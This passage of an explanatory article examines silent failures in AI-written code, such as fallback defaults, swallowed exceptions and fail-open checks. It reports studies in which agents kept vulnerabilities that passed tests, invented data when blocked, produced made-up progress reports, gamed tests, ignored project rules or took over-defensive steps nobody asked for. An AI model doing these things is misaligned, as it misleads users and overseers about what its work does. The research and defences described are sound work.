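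OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, groups such weaknesses into broader risks. Its Top Ten lists the most critical risks to web applications, and OWASP describes it as a "standard awareness document" for developers. In the current list, OWASP (2025) ranks "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" tenth (A10).

MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists the 24 CWE entries in this category, including failing open, detecting an error without acting on it, and catching generic exceptions. Other entries cover uncaught exceptions, division by zero, and error messages that reveal sensitive information. A count of A10 findings would therefore not separate programs that hide errors from programs that reveal too much about them.

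The category's addition to the 2025 list does not show that AI has made the problem more common. OWASP asked contributors for data from 2021 to 2024, before most of the growth in coding agents. It also planned to use a survey to identify up to two risks that developers consider important but that the data may not yet reflect. longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* reports that, according to OWASP project leader Brian Glas, the category had been just outside the top ten for several years and finally moved in for reasons other than data on existing flaws.

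### Vulnerabilities that pass the tests

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studies security holes in code that agents wrote or repaired. It uses "silent failure" to mean code that passes its functional tests but still contains a vulnerability, whether or not the code swallows an exception or uses a fallback.

The team gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent systems, all running OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. Some tasks asked the agents to write a secure version of insecure code, and others asked them to repair a known vulnerability in a real project. The agents produced 1,030 valid results. Automated security checks flagged 252 that had passed the functional tests, and a manual review confirmed 170 of those as silent failures.

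In one typical case, an agent had to fix code that built a system command from user input, which let attackers inject their own commands. The agent added a length check on the input and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

Bai and colleagues sorted the 170 cases by what went wrong:

| Code | Cases |
|---|---|
| Insecure API Preserved | 42 |
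| Introduced New Vulnerability | 41 |
| Weak Mitigation | 36 |
| Missing Mitigation | 22 |
| Hardcoded Secret | 10 |
| Deployment Context Risk | 9 |
| Missing Sanitization | 4 |
| Unsafe Default Retained | 4 |
| Ambiguous Repair Intent | 1 |
| Vulnerable Test Code | 1 |

None of the ten codes covers error handling. The closest are Hardcoded Secret and Unsafe Default Retained, which together account for 14 cases, or 8 percent. The first covers passwords and keys written directly into the code. Bai and colleagues note that the login code around them is often correct, which makes them easy to overlook. The second covers insecure settings that the agent left unchanged, such as default passwords. A fallback like "dev-secret" might fall under either, but not every hardcoded secret is a fallback.

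The larger groups, such as Weak Mitigation, could include a few fail-open handlers, but the study was not designed to find them. One automated check looked for known insecure patterns. The other gave points for risky features, mainly dangerous operations such as running a system command, and flagged code that scored at least 15. Under the published formula, code that only reads data from a web request scores 4, or 14 if it also still contains the original flaw. A permission check that returns `True` after a timeout contains no dangerous operation, so it could easily pass.

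The 170 cases are 16.5 percent of the results. That share is not an estimate of how often agents write insecure code, because the team chose many of the tasks to find more examples of particular patterns, and because GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models.

Weak Mitigation, where the agent added a defense that an attacker could get around, had the highest average risk score of any code with more than one case. Bai and colleagues point out that a visible defense can make code look safe when it is not. A check that fails open can mislead in the same way, because a reviewer who sees that the refund page calls `may_refund` may conclude that the page is protected. According to MITRE, the least harm that failing open does is to give administrators a false sense of security.

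### Whether AI-written checks fail open more often

Vulnerability databases contain recent examples of failing open. GCVE's *CWE-636* lists 129 vulnerabilities. One, from 2026, concerns the AI agent software OpenClaw, whose connection to the chat service Mattermost could "fall open" when a message's channel type was missing. GitHub later withdrew this notice as a duplicate. CVELogic's *CWE-390* includes a May 2026 flaw in `pam_usb`, a tool for logging in to Linux computers with a USB stick. Versions before 0.9.1 silently ignored permission errors when opening input devices. Neither entry attributes the faulty code to an AI model.

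The evidence that AI-written security checks fail open more often is indirect. Parris found a higher rate of swallowed exceptions in AI files, which would have this effect if it extends to security checks. But Parris did not report security checks separately, and some swallowed exceptions make a check fail closed.

An agent may also prefer `return True` because it gets the page working in a sandbox. If the sandbox has no identity service, the fail-closed version shows an error every time the agent runs the refund page, as the missing API key did on the sales page. The agent could add the handler to avoid that error and leave it in the finished code.

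Researchers could test this by having some agents build such pages with a working identity service and others build them without one. They would then request each page as a user without permission while the service is off.

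## What hidden errors cost later

If a program returns a default value instead of raising an exception, nobody may notice the fault for weeks. By then, fixing the faulty line is the smallest part of the job. Someone also has to trace a wrong figure back to that line, correct every record that contains the figure, and check the code that people or agents have since built on the faulty line.

### A month of wrong prices

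Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day and looks up the exchange rate once for each. The service is sometimes slow, so 2 percent of lookups fail and `get_rate` returns 1.0. The shop's accountant discovers this after 30 days. With these invented numbers, the count of wrong orders is

10,000 × 0.02 × 30 = 6,000.

If each was for a $100 item with a correct price of €92, the shop has overcharged its customers by €48,000 in total.

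The error barely shows in the shop's figures. With 98 percent of orders at €92 and 2 percent at €100, the average order is €92.16, less than 0.2 percent too high. If one overcharged customer in 1,000 complains, the shop receives six complaints in a month, and the support staff may refund each customer without suspecting a common cause.

If `get_rate` reported the failure by raising an exception, about 200 customers a day would see an error message instead of a price. But the share of failed requests would jump on the day of the release, and a team that fixed the problem within two hours would have about 17 failed orders and no wrong ones.

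A complete failure can do less damage than a partial one. If a misspelled name makes every lookup fail, the average order rises by almost 9 percent, and someone may notice within half a day. By then the shop has 5,000 wrong orders, fewer than the occasional failure produces in a month.

### Tracing a price to a failed lookup

The accountant reports that some payments do not match the price list. The handler discarded the exception, so there is no traceback. The programmer has only a wrong price, which could come from the catalogue, a discount, the tax calculation or the currency conversion. When they test `get_rate`, it will probably return 0.92.

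Programmers usually find bugs by running the code repeatedly. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) cites a study of 89 debugging episodes in which developers edited and ran their code an average of seven times before fixing a defect. If each run makes one lookup and 2 percent of lookups fail, the failure has only a 13 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁷) of appearing in seven runs. The chance reaches roughly 50 percent after 35 runs.

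The person debugging AI-written code may be reading it for the first time. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) points out that they have to work out the model's intent without access to the reasons behind the design. A colleague who wrote `return 1.0` last month might remember why, but if an agent wrote it, the explanation may have been in a conversation that nobody kept.

Even a program that reports its errors can lose their cause. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one production system for AI agents, describes a request that failed because a backup model provider had run out of free quota. The provider's response included this cause, but one program wrapped the response in a general error, the next never read the contents, and a third shortened what was left to a status code and a brief reason. The final message showed that a request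 had failed but not that the quota was used up.

The same system had 67 automatic checks that did nothing for months. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file, but the code for these checks was in a field with a different name. The program therefore ran empty code for each one and recorded a pass. The fault came to light only when a new check still passed after deliberate sabotage that should have made it fail.

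### Correcting the records

Fixing `get_rate` does not correct existing orders. The shop first has to find the 6,000 wrong orders among 300,000. If it stored the exchange rate with each order, a programmer can search for euro orders with a rate of exactly 1.0. If it stored only the final price, the programmer has to recalculate every order using the rate on the day of the order and any discounts that applied. A more plausible default would make the wrong orders harder to find. If the function had returned 0.92 after each failure while the true rate moved between 0.91 and 0.93, the wrong rates would look correct.

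By then, other systems have copied the prices. If each order also appears on an invoice, in the accounts and in a sales report, there are 18,000 more wrong entries. The shop can regenerate the sales report, but it may have to send customers corrected invoices and amend a tax return it has already filed.

A script could refund €8 to every affected customer, but some have already returned the item and received the full €100, and others have complained and received a refund. If the script cannot settle one order in ten, and each of those 600 orders takes a person five minutes, staff will spend 50 hours on them. No script can undo decisions people based on the wrong figures, such as ordering extra stock.

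### Code that comes to rely on the default

Other code may also have come to depend on the fallback. Suppose an agent adds a gift card page during the month. The agent reads `get_rate`, sees that the function always returns a number, and doesn't write an exception handler.

When the programmer finally changes `get_rate` to raise an exception, the gift card page crashes during the next outage and any test that expects 1.0 fails, so the correction looks like the mistake. An agent given only the failing test and a request to fix it might restore the fallback.

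Such a correction takes more work when the function has more callers. On the first day, only the price display called `get_rate`, and its author could have decided in a few minutes what to show during an outage. A month later, someone has to make that decision for the gift cards, refunds and reports as well.

### Debugging time

Failures that appear immediately are fairly quick to fix. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, 31.7 percent of agent-generated projects needed manual debugging, which took the researchers an average of 15 minutes for each affected project. At that rate, debugging a batch of 100 generated projects would take about eight hours. The researchers knew from the start that something was wrong because the affected projects didn't run.

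*AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) interviewed 20 developers. All of them said that AI tools saved time, but nine said they constantly had to review, validate and debug the results, which sometimes used up much of the time saved. In a similar personal estimate, Twiss said that a task that once took five hours with an AI assistant now more often takes seven or eight. Neither source separates hidden errors from other kinds, so the harm from a silent fallback still has to be inferred from examples like the shop's.

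### Mishandled errors in large systems

The effects of bad error handling are better documented in software written by people. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly selected, user-reported failures in five widely used systems that store and process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data.

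In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly. The same was true of only 25 percent of the other failures. This implies that roughly half of the failures involving such mishandling were catastrophic, compared with about 3 percent of the rest.

The catastrophic failures break down as follows:

| Fault | Share of catastrophic failures |
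|---|---|
| Handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| Handler caught too many kinds of exception and shut the system down | 8% |
| Handler contained a note to finish it later | 2% |
| Other faults that any test of the handler would have exposed | 23% |
| Complex faults in error handling | 34% |
| No incorrect error handling | 8% |

A failure in HBase, a database, shows how an ignored error can destroy data. When a section of a table grows too large, HBase splits it in two. In this case, it removed the old section from its index, but a file system fault caused an exception when it tried to create the new ones. The handler only logged "split failed", which left the old section missing from the index and the new ones uncreated. The developers fixed this with one line that retries the split.

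The 92 percent figure covers much more than swallowed exceptions. It also includes handlers that did too much. In HDFS, a file system spread over many machines, a broad catch shut down every storage machine after a brief fault in the central one. The row closest to the code in this report, for errors that the handler ignored or only logged, covers 12 failures.

The study also provides little evidence about wrong values. Users reported an incorrect result in 44 of the 198 failures, but only one of those was catastrophic by the study's definition. The shop's 6,000 wrong prices would not count as catastrophic either, because the shop stayed open and every customer could place an order. The figures also don't show how often a swallowed exception leads to disaster, because the sample contains only failures that users reported.

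Almost all of the ignored errors were logged. Of the 198 failures, 76 percent produced an explicit error message. But when Yuan and colleagues reproduced 73 of the failures with as little activity as possible, the median failure still produced 824 log messages, so an engineer had to know what to look for.

The team then wrote a program that searches Java code for handlers that are empty, only log the error, contain a note that they are unfinished, or shut the system down after catching a broad range of exceptions. In nine widely used systems, the program found 121 bugs and 379 other cases of bad practice. One empty handler in HBase could have lost data by ignoring an exception that occurs if a number grows too large to store. Its developers had written in a comment that the exception would never happen. The team also found that it had written five empty handlers in its own program only to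 make the code compile.

### When agents build on agents' code

In a growing number of projects, agents work on code that other agents wrote. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes later work harder. Its method, CodeThread, turns one programming task into two.

The team starts with a real change to an open-source project and the tests that show whether the change works. They delete the bodies of the functions involved, leaving only the names and inputs, and an agent rewrites the missing code from a description. The rewritten code must pass the tests of existing behavior and still fail the tests for the change. The project now has two versions that appear to do the same thing, one with the original human code and one with the agent's. An agent using the same model then tries to make the change in each version, and the team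 uses the original tests to check whether it succeeded.

The team drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and used four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. The main comparison covers the 406 tasks on which every model's first step met the conditions. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the agent built on agent code instead of human code.

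| Benchmark | Claude | GPT-5 | GLM | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop, for GLM on SWE-Bench Pro, was from 45.2 to 32.0 percent. The FeatBench results mean little on their own, because that benchmark contributed only 16 tasks and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop amounts to two of them. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does).

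To find out why, Patel and colleagues looked at the 454 cases in which an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. In 64 percent of them, it succeeded only on the human code. The team then used a statistical model to see which features of the code went with this outcome. In simplified form, the model is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *I* + other terms,

where *p* is the probability that the agent succeeded only on the human code. *I* is 1 if the first agent had changed how the code checks its input or handles errors, and 0 otherwise. The other terms include the difficulty of the task and several standard measures of complexity. The estimate of *b* was about 0.60, so a change in input or error handling multiplied the odds by *e*^0.60, or 1.83. If the probability would otherwise be 60 percent, for example, it rises to about 73 percent.

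The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.15 to 2.92, so the association is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. The standard measures of complexity mostly showed no clear association. The whole model explained only a small part of the variation.

In one pair from the appendix, the human version of the C function `clusterManagerMoveSlot` returns zero when it fails, to signal the failure to the caller. The agent's version checks the error message for certain keywords and, if it finds them, prints the error and continues without returning zero. The agent that made the later change left this silent fallback in place, and a test of the new work failed because of it.

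### How much of the drop comes from hidden errors

CodeThread's measure of input and error handling does not isolate silent fallbacks. A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, compared the agent's first step with the human code and chose one of ten labels. The team then merged three of these labels:

- **Silent fallback:** the agent's code substitutes a default or converts a value, and the function continues.
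- **Input gating:** the agent added or removed a check that stops the function early.
- **Error handling:** the agent's code raises, catches or passes on exceptions differently.

The 1.83 ratio counts silent fallbacks together with added checks that raise an exception, even though those checks follow the fail-fast rule. It also counts cases where the code raises a different type of exception from the human code. Patel and colleagues do not report a separate estimate for silent fallbacks. The merged label seems reliable, since a manual check confirmed it in 48 of 50 cases and a second language model gave a similar ratio of 1.70.

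The comparison also treats the human code as correct. The original project's developers wrote the later tests for the human version, so an agent's code could fail them by handling an error in a different but defensible way. The descriptions may also have caused some of the differences, because a language model wrote them. One description, for a function in the astronomy library Astropy, includes an instruction to handle an edge case "gracefully" by returning a table of zeros.

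The team next examined 262 cases in which the agent's first step differed from the human code and the later change succeeded only on the human version. In 85.9 percent of them, the difference remained fully present after the later change, so agents evidently tend not to clean up such differences while working on something else. But DeepSeek attributed the failing test to the difference in only 54 of the 262 cases (20.6 percent) and classified most of the other failures as unrelated to it. The 262 cases also seem to include every kind of difference except pure style, so error handling probably accounts for only some of those 54.

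An agent made the later change in every comparison. A human maintainer might spot a strange fallback and remove it, or might take longer than an agent to understand it. The experiment also covers only two steps, whereas a real function may go through dozens of changes. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and stronger ones might write different code or work better with existing code.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a similar effect without a fallback or swallowed exception. An agent updated a library for reading schedules to work under Python 3. Its change passed the tests but left some names undefined in code that the tests did not run. A later task required the library to accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. The agent solved this task on the developers' version of the library, but on the agent-modified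 version 8 of 10 tests failed because the new change made the code with the undefined names run, although that code was unrelated to the task.

### Whether the logs help

When someone investigates a wrong price or a lost order, the logs may be the only record of what happened. In *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how useful the logs of AI-written systems are for finding faults. They asked agents to build 200 applications, each made up of several cooperating services, from written specifications. They then caused 13 kinds of fault, such as shutting down the database or slowing the network, and searched the logs for a message that pointed to the fault.

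The logs contained a clear message for 4.95 percent of the faults with GPT-5.5, 6.32 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 and 13.99 percent with Gemini 3.5 Flash. These rates include applications that never ran properly. Without those applications, the rates were between 6.6 and 20.6 percent. Even when the team shut down the database, the logs contained a clear message in only 7.6 percent of cases across the three models.

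Most of the applications logged incoming requests and status codes, but the logs rarely showed which service had failed or how. In a second test, the team removed the logging and similar code from 1,223 pieces of existing software and asked agents to restore it. The agents were better at choosing where to record something than what to record, which is consistent with the first finding.

The low rates do not show that the applications swallowed exceptions, because the team did not inspect the exception handlers and did not count general messages such as "request failed". Some of the faults, like a wrong clock, may cause no exception. The team also had no human-written applications for comparison. The 76 percent that Yuan and colleagues found is not a fair baseline, because they started from failures serious enough for users to report.

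Tao and colleagues also gave the agents written guidance based on about 200 changes engineers had made while diagnosing real failures. The guidance raised GPT-5.5's rate by 8.7 points, Gemini's by 2.5 and Claude's by 1.0.

### Who repairs the logs

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 pull requests from agents with 3,276 from people in 81 open-source projects. Agents changed log messages less often than people did in 58 percent of the projects that had any such changes. In a typical project, the difference was about 16 percent. But in more than half of the projects, agents used error-level messages and placed logs in exception handlers at similar rates to people. The largest gaps were elsewhere, such as inside loops, where people more often logged normal operation.

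Logging changed again before the project accepted the pull request in 77 percent of the agents' pull requests that touched logging and in 82 percent of the human ones. People made 72.5 percent of these later changes to the agents' logging, and automated accounts made the rest. Ouatiti and colleagues call these people "silent janitors" because they usually fixed the logs without leaving a review comment.

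That description is fair, but the figures do not show that agents create extra work. People made 99.5 percent of the later changes in human pull requests, and those pull requests needed changes slightly more often than the agents' did. Some of the changes may also be ordinary development rather than repairs.

Asking for better logs did not help much. The study reports that agents failed to follow logging requests 67 percent of the time, but that figure appears to be based on 15 requests in task descriptions, five of which agents met. Logging instructions in files that projects keep for agents also applied to 36 pull requests, but agents followed them in only three. Some agents may never have received the files.

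The study follows each log message only until the project accepts the pull request, so it cannot show who adds missing messages later, after an unexplained outage.

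## What reduces silent failures

The instructions an agent receives before it writes any code are the earliest chance to prevent silent failures. Later measures include reviewing the finished code, testing how it behaves when a service breaks, and monitoring the live system. Training could make models less likely to write code that fails silently, but only the companies that train them can do that.

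### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, includes a recommended prompt for coding agents. The prompt rules out broad catches, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks" (the 1.0 in `get_rate` is one), and instructs the model to pass errors on or make them visible.

Other lines in the same prompt could encourage silent failures. The model should deliver working code by default, and if details are missing, it should "make reasonable assumptions" and finish a working version. When the sales page has no API key, a model could treat sample figures as a reasonable assumption. The model may instead end its turn with "an explicit blocker" and a specific question, but only if it is "truly blocked", which OpenAI does not define. The prompt also lets code return early on invalid input if it logs the problem or notifies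 someone in the project's usual way, so a log line that nobody reads would be enough.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its general guide to current Claude models, includes a sample instruction not to add error handling, fallbacks or validation for situations that cannot happen, and to validate only what comes from outside, such as user input and external services. This discourages needless `try` blocks around a project's own code, but it does not forbid returning 1.0 when the exchange-rate service fails, because that service is external and outages do happen. Anthropic offers the instruction as a remedy for over-engineering by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* repeats the rule almost unchanged for a later model.

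Another sample in the general guide covers test gaming. Under it, Claude should not hard-code values or write code that works only for the test inputs, which rules out the version of `get_rate` that always returns 0.92. If a task is infeasible or a test is wrong, Claude should tell the user instead of working around the problem. For agents that handle payments or financial figures, Anthropic recommends a stricter text, which allows figures that the documents on file do not support only in a separate, labelled what-if version. An agent following this rule could not put sample sales in the main table. Anthropic adds that the text guides Claude but enforces nothing.

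Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends that when part of a task is blocked, the model finish the rest, then state exactly what it left out and why. But the guide also recommends telling the model that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions, which it warns can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. An owner who wants to hear about a missing key may need to list it as a reason to stop.

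### Project rules and whether agents follow them

Programmers can add their own rules in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. A rule for the shop might look like this:

```text
If a price, exchange rate or permission lookup fails, raise an exception.
Never return a default for these values.
If the recommendation service times out, show best sellers and count each use.
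```

Telling the model which fallback is acceptable is more useful than telling it to "handle errors properly". Codex combines the instruction files it finds from the project's main folder down to the current one, and files closer to the current folder override earlier ones, so the payments folder can have stricter rules than the rest of the project.

The agent has to follow the rule alongside many others. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, a 2026 census of these files, reports that the median length of a project's instructions is 818 words. The most common specific subjects were verifying work before declaring it done (49.7 percent of projects) and writing tests (48.2 percent). *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that without supporting tools, nobody may notice when an agent has missed a rule.

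Agents fail to follow many of the instructions that projects give them. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from real projects against the commits agents made while those instructions applied. For each instruction, a language model wrote a small program that tested whether a commit complied. The average compliance rate was 59.8 percent, but agents followed 54.4 percent of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3 percent.

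Some of this split comes from small samples. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and about a quarter applied to only one, which forces a result of 0 or 100 percent. Still, among instructions that applied to at least five commits, agents followed 86 percent either always or never. Agents may therefore always follow a rule against silent fallbacks in one project and never follow it in another, so the programmer has to check whether they follow it in theirs.

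The 59.8 percent figure is rough because, in a manual check, only 67 of 94 test programs correctly tested what the instruction required. Some of the rest were too strict, for instance demanding a file name that the instruction gave only as an example, and many others reported compliance whenever they found nothing to check. Voria and colleagues do not report a separate rate for error handling.

*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) cites research in which leading models took unnecessary defensive actions that the task had ruled out in 11.2 to 58.7 percent of runs. These actions were steps in the agent's own work, such as extra checks, not exception handlers in the code. In the study by Ouatiti and colleagues, agents failed to follow 67 percent of the logging requests, but the sample was very small.

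Anthropic reports better results from its own tests. Telling Fable 5 to check every claim in a progress report against a tool's output "nearly eliminated" made-up reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Telling Fable 5.1 to leave out unrequested additions reduced them substantially, with no measurable change in task success. Anthropic gives no figures for either result, and neither test counted silent fallbacks. A direct test would give an agent the same tasks with and without a rule against fallbacks, then run the finished programs with the services they depend on switched off.

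Longer instructions are not necessarily better. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic found contradictory instructions within single requests and removed more than 80 percent of Claude Code's standing prompt for newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. However, if those evaluations score only whether the code works, they would not show an increase in silent fallbacks.

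### Better information while the agent works

An agent's response to an error can depend on how the error reaches it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) gave two small open models tasks that needed data they had no permission to read, so any result file had to contain invented data. When a software layer changed how the error reached the models, they reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no result files. Without the layer, they reported it in seven of 12 runs and wrote a result file with invented data in five.

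The layer did not help with every fault. When the error was temporary, the larger model passed all six runs with the layer and three without it, while the smaller model passed two with it and three without. The samples are tiny and the models weak, but the results suggest that developers of agent software can reduce invented data without retraining the model.

Another approach is to give the model more information about exceptions. *CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes exception handlers for Android apps. The system first collects `try` blocks from thousands of existing projects to learn which functions tend to raise which exceptions. For a new piece of code, it traces the chain of calls through the project and asks a language model which exception is likely. It then finds the 20 most similar handlers in other projects, and the model summarizes them as a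 template and fills it in for the new code.

The team tested the handlers on 100 cases from four apps, using tests that triggered the exceptions. With GPT-4o, 29 percent of CatchAll's handlers passed, compared with 25 percent for a general method that searches the project for relevant code and 13 percent for GPT-4o with only the code snippet. The four-case lead over the general method could easily be chance, but the gain over the snippet-only prompt is clearer. The record of which functions raise which exceptions mattered most, and without it CatchAll's pass rate fell to 9 percent.

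CatchAll also predicted the exact exception type in 53.6 percent of cases, compared with 39.2 percent for the plain prompt. That could help a model replace a broad catch with a narrow one. But the system always writes a handler, even where having none would be better. The example template in its prompt logs the error and assigns a default value, and Tao, Gu and colleagues criticize another method for merely passing the exception on. Their benchmark treats the developers' original handlers as correct. If a project's developers habitually swallowed exceptions, a system that learns the project's conventions would swallow them too.

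After the model writes the code, a programmer can also ask it to search its changes for exception handlers that return a stand-in value and rewrite them to raise a descriptive error. It may be easier for a model to find a named pattern in finished code than to avoid it while solving another problem. The request should exempt approved fallbacks, or the model may remove them too.

In the closest available test, a second pass over the code made results worse. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 300 bug-fixing tasks in 12 Python projects, each with an instruction file. With the file alone, 67.0 percent of the final changes broke none of the rules Sharma could check automatically. The share fell to 50.3 percent when a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed the changes against the file and requested corrections for up to five rounds. The reviewer had to check a whole file of rules, so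 a search for one pattern might do better. Anthropic recommends giving the check to a separate agent with a fresh context, which it says tends to work better than self-critique.

### Static rules

Linters are static analysis tools that warn about suspicious code. Ruff and Pylint for Python and ESLint for JavaScript have several rules for swallowed errors, some of which a project may have to turn on.

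| Tool | Rule | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Ruff | `E722` (bare-except) | `except:` without a type |
| Ruff | `BLE001` (blind-except) | `except Exception`, unless the handler re-raises the exception or logs it with a traceback |
| Ruff | `S110` (try-except-pass) | a broad handler that contains only `pass` |
| Ruff | `RUF006` (asyncio-dangling-task) | a background task that the code starts without keeping a reference to it |
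| Pylint | `W0702` (bare-except) | `except:` without a type |
| Pylint | `W0718` (broad-exception-caught) | `except Exception`, unless the handler raises an exception |
| ESLint | `no-empty` | an empty block, including an empty `catch`, unless it contains a comment |

`BLE001` and `W0718` both flag the version of `get_rate` that returns 1.0. An agent can clear both warnings by changing `Exception` to `requests.RequestException`, but the function still returns 1.0 during an outage. The agent can also add a comment that turns off the warning. In ESLint, a comment inside an empty `catch` block is enough to clear the warning about that block. `RUF006` flags the `save_order` function that reports success too early, but storing the task in a variable satisfies the rule even if no code checks whether the task failed.

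None of these rules flags `data.get("rate", 1.0)` or the signature check that returns `True` after a `ValueError`. A linter cannot determine that 1.0 is a bad default for an exchange rate while 12 is a sensible one for a font size. AIRA's scanner looks for fallbacks but cannot distinguish harmful ones from sensible ones either.

A team can write its own stricter rule, such as one that flags every exception handler that returns a fixed value. That rule would find the 1.0 but also flag harmless code, such as a function that tests whether text is a valid number and returns `False` if the conversion fails. The rule may still be worth a few false alarms in folders with code that sets prices or permissions.

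Sharma's ContextCov creates such rules automatically. It uses a language model to turn a project's written instructions into small programs that search the code, block forbidden commands or check dependencies between parts of the project. When the agent breaks a rule, it receives an error that names the rule and, for violations in code, the file and line. The agent can respond to this error as it would to a traceback.

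With ContextCov's checks, 88.3 percent of the final changes broke none of the rules, compared with 67.0 percent for the instruction file alone. The agent also fixed slightly more bugs, 57.3 percent compared with 53.0 percent. The comparison favors ContextCov because the same checks guided its runs and graded all the results. People who reviewed a sample of the violations the checks found in existing code judged 83 percent to be real. All the violations that remained at the end were in the code itself rather than in commands or project structure, and a rule about exceptions would also apply to the code itself.

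A simple program cannot check every rule. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that learns rules from users' corrections, sorts them into four groups. An ordinary program can enforce rules in the first group, such as "no bare `except`". Rules in the second group, such as one against defaults that a customer could mistake for a real price, require a language model to interpret the code and the evidence from running it. The third group contains clear rules for which the system cannot build a reliable check, so it gives them to the agent only as guidance. The fourth contains ambiguous rules, which the system leaves inactive. The system also tests each new check on examples that follow the rule, examples that break it and examples where it does not apply.

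### Breaking the service on purpose

Fault injection tests what the customer sees, regardless of how the error handler is written. The following test requests the euro price of a $100 item under four faults.

```python
def refuse(*args, **kwargs):
    raise requests.ConnectionError

def reply(status, body):
    response = requests.Response()
    response.status_code = status
    response._content = body
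    return lambda *args, **kwargs: response

FAULTS = {
    "service down":  refuse,
    "key rejected":  reply(401, b'{"error": "invalid key"}'),
    "field renamed": reply(200, b'{"value": 0.92}'),
    "not data":      reply(200, b"<html>Maintenance</html>"),
}

@pytest.mark.parametrize("fault", FAULTS)
def test_page_reports_fault(monkeypatch, client, fault):
    monkeypatch.setattr(requests, "get", FAULTS[fault])
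    page = client.get("/item/42?currency=EUR")
    assert "Euro prices are unavailable" in page.text
    assert "€" not in page.text
```

Here `client` is a test tool that requests pages from the shop as a browser would. The exchange-rate service first refuses the connection, then rejects the shop's key, then renames the `rate` field, and finally sends a web page instead of data. Each time, the shop's page must show the message and no euro price.

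The version of `get_rate` that returns 1.0 fails all four tests because the page shows €100. Narrowing the exception type or using `data.get("rate", 1.0)` doesn't help, because at least one fault still produces a price. The tests also fail if the function lets the exception through but nobody has written the message. A page that always showed the message would pass, so the shop also needs an ordinary test that checks for €92. If the shop uses saved rates, this test must start with no saved rates.

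The owner should choose the message before the agent starts, so the agent doesn't write tests that expect 1.0. Letting the agent run the tests while it works also helps, because a failed test makes visible the error that its exception handler had hidden.

The same method works for input. A test of the dose calculator could leave out the patient's weight, or enter it as text, and pass only if the calculator refuses to give a dose. A test of the sales page could remove the API key and fail if any number appears in the table.

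Such tests cover only the faults that someone has listed. If the service sends 9.2 instead of 0.92, all four tests still pass, and the page shows €920. The number of cases also grows quickly. A shop with five outside services and four faults for each needs 20 tests. Testing every pair of faults from two different services would take another 160.

The best evidence for fault injection comes from human-written software. In Yuan and colleagues' study of large data systems, 23 percent of the catastrophic failures came from faults that any test of the error-handling code would have exposed. That figure excludes handlers that ignored an error or were unfinished, many of which fault injection would also catch.

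### Result types, labels and alerts

A function can return its failures in a form that callers cannot mistake for a result.

```python
@dataclass
class Rate:
    value: float
    origin: str            # "live", "saved" or "sample"
    fetched_at: datetime

@dataclass
class RateUnavailable:
    reason: str

def get_rate(source: str, target: str) -> Rate | RateUnavailable:
    ...
```

The last line declares that `get_rate` returns either a rate or an explanation of why there is none. If the gift card page multiplies a price by `get_rate("USD", "EUR").value`, a type checker reports an error, because `RateUnavailable` has no `value`. The author then has to decide what the page should show during an outage. Rust's built-in `Result` type serves the same purpose.

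A caller can still handle a failure badly. In Rust, adding `.unwrap_or(1.0)` to a result replaces any failure with 1.0. An empty handler likewise satisfies Java's rule about foreseeable exceptions. Python ignores declared types when it runs a program, so the protection depends on running the type checker. Even so, the careless default now appears in the code that sets the price, where a reviewer can judge it more easily.

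The `origin` field records where a value came from. The page can use it to show a "Sample data" banner, and the accounts can leave out every order whose rate is neither live nor saved. Similar labels in the database would separate fictional customers from real ones and make it possible to find every order priced with a fallback rate in one search.

A label can be wrong, because an agent that writes sample figures could also label them "live", especially if a test requires that value. The safest place to set the label to "live" is in the function that contacts the service, after a valid response arrives. Reviewers can then treat any other line that sets it to "live" as suspicious.

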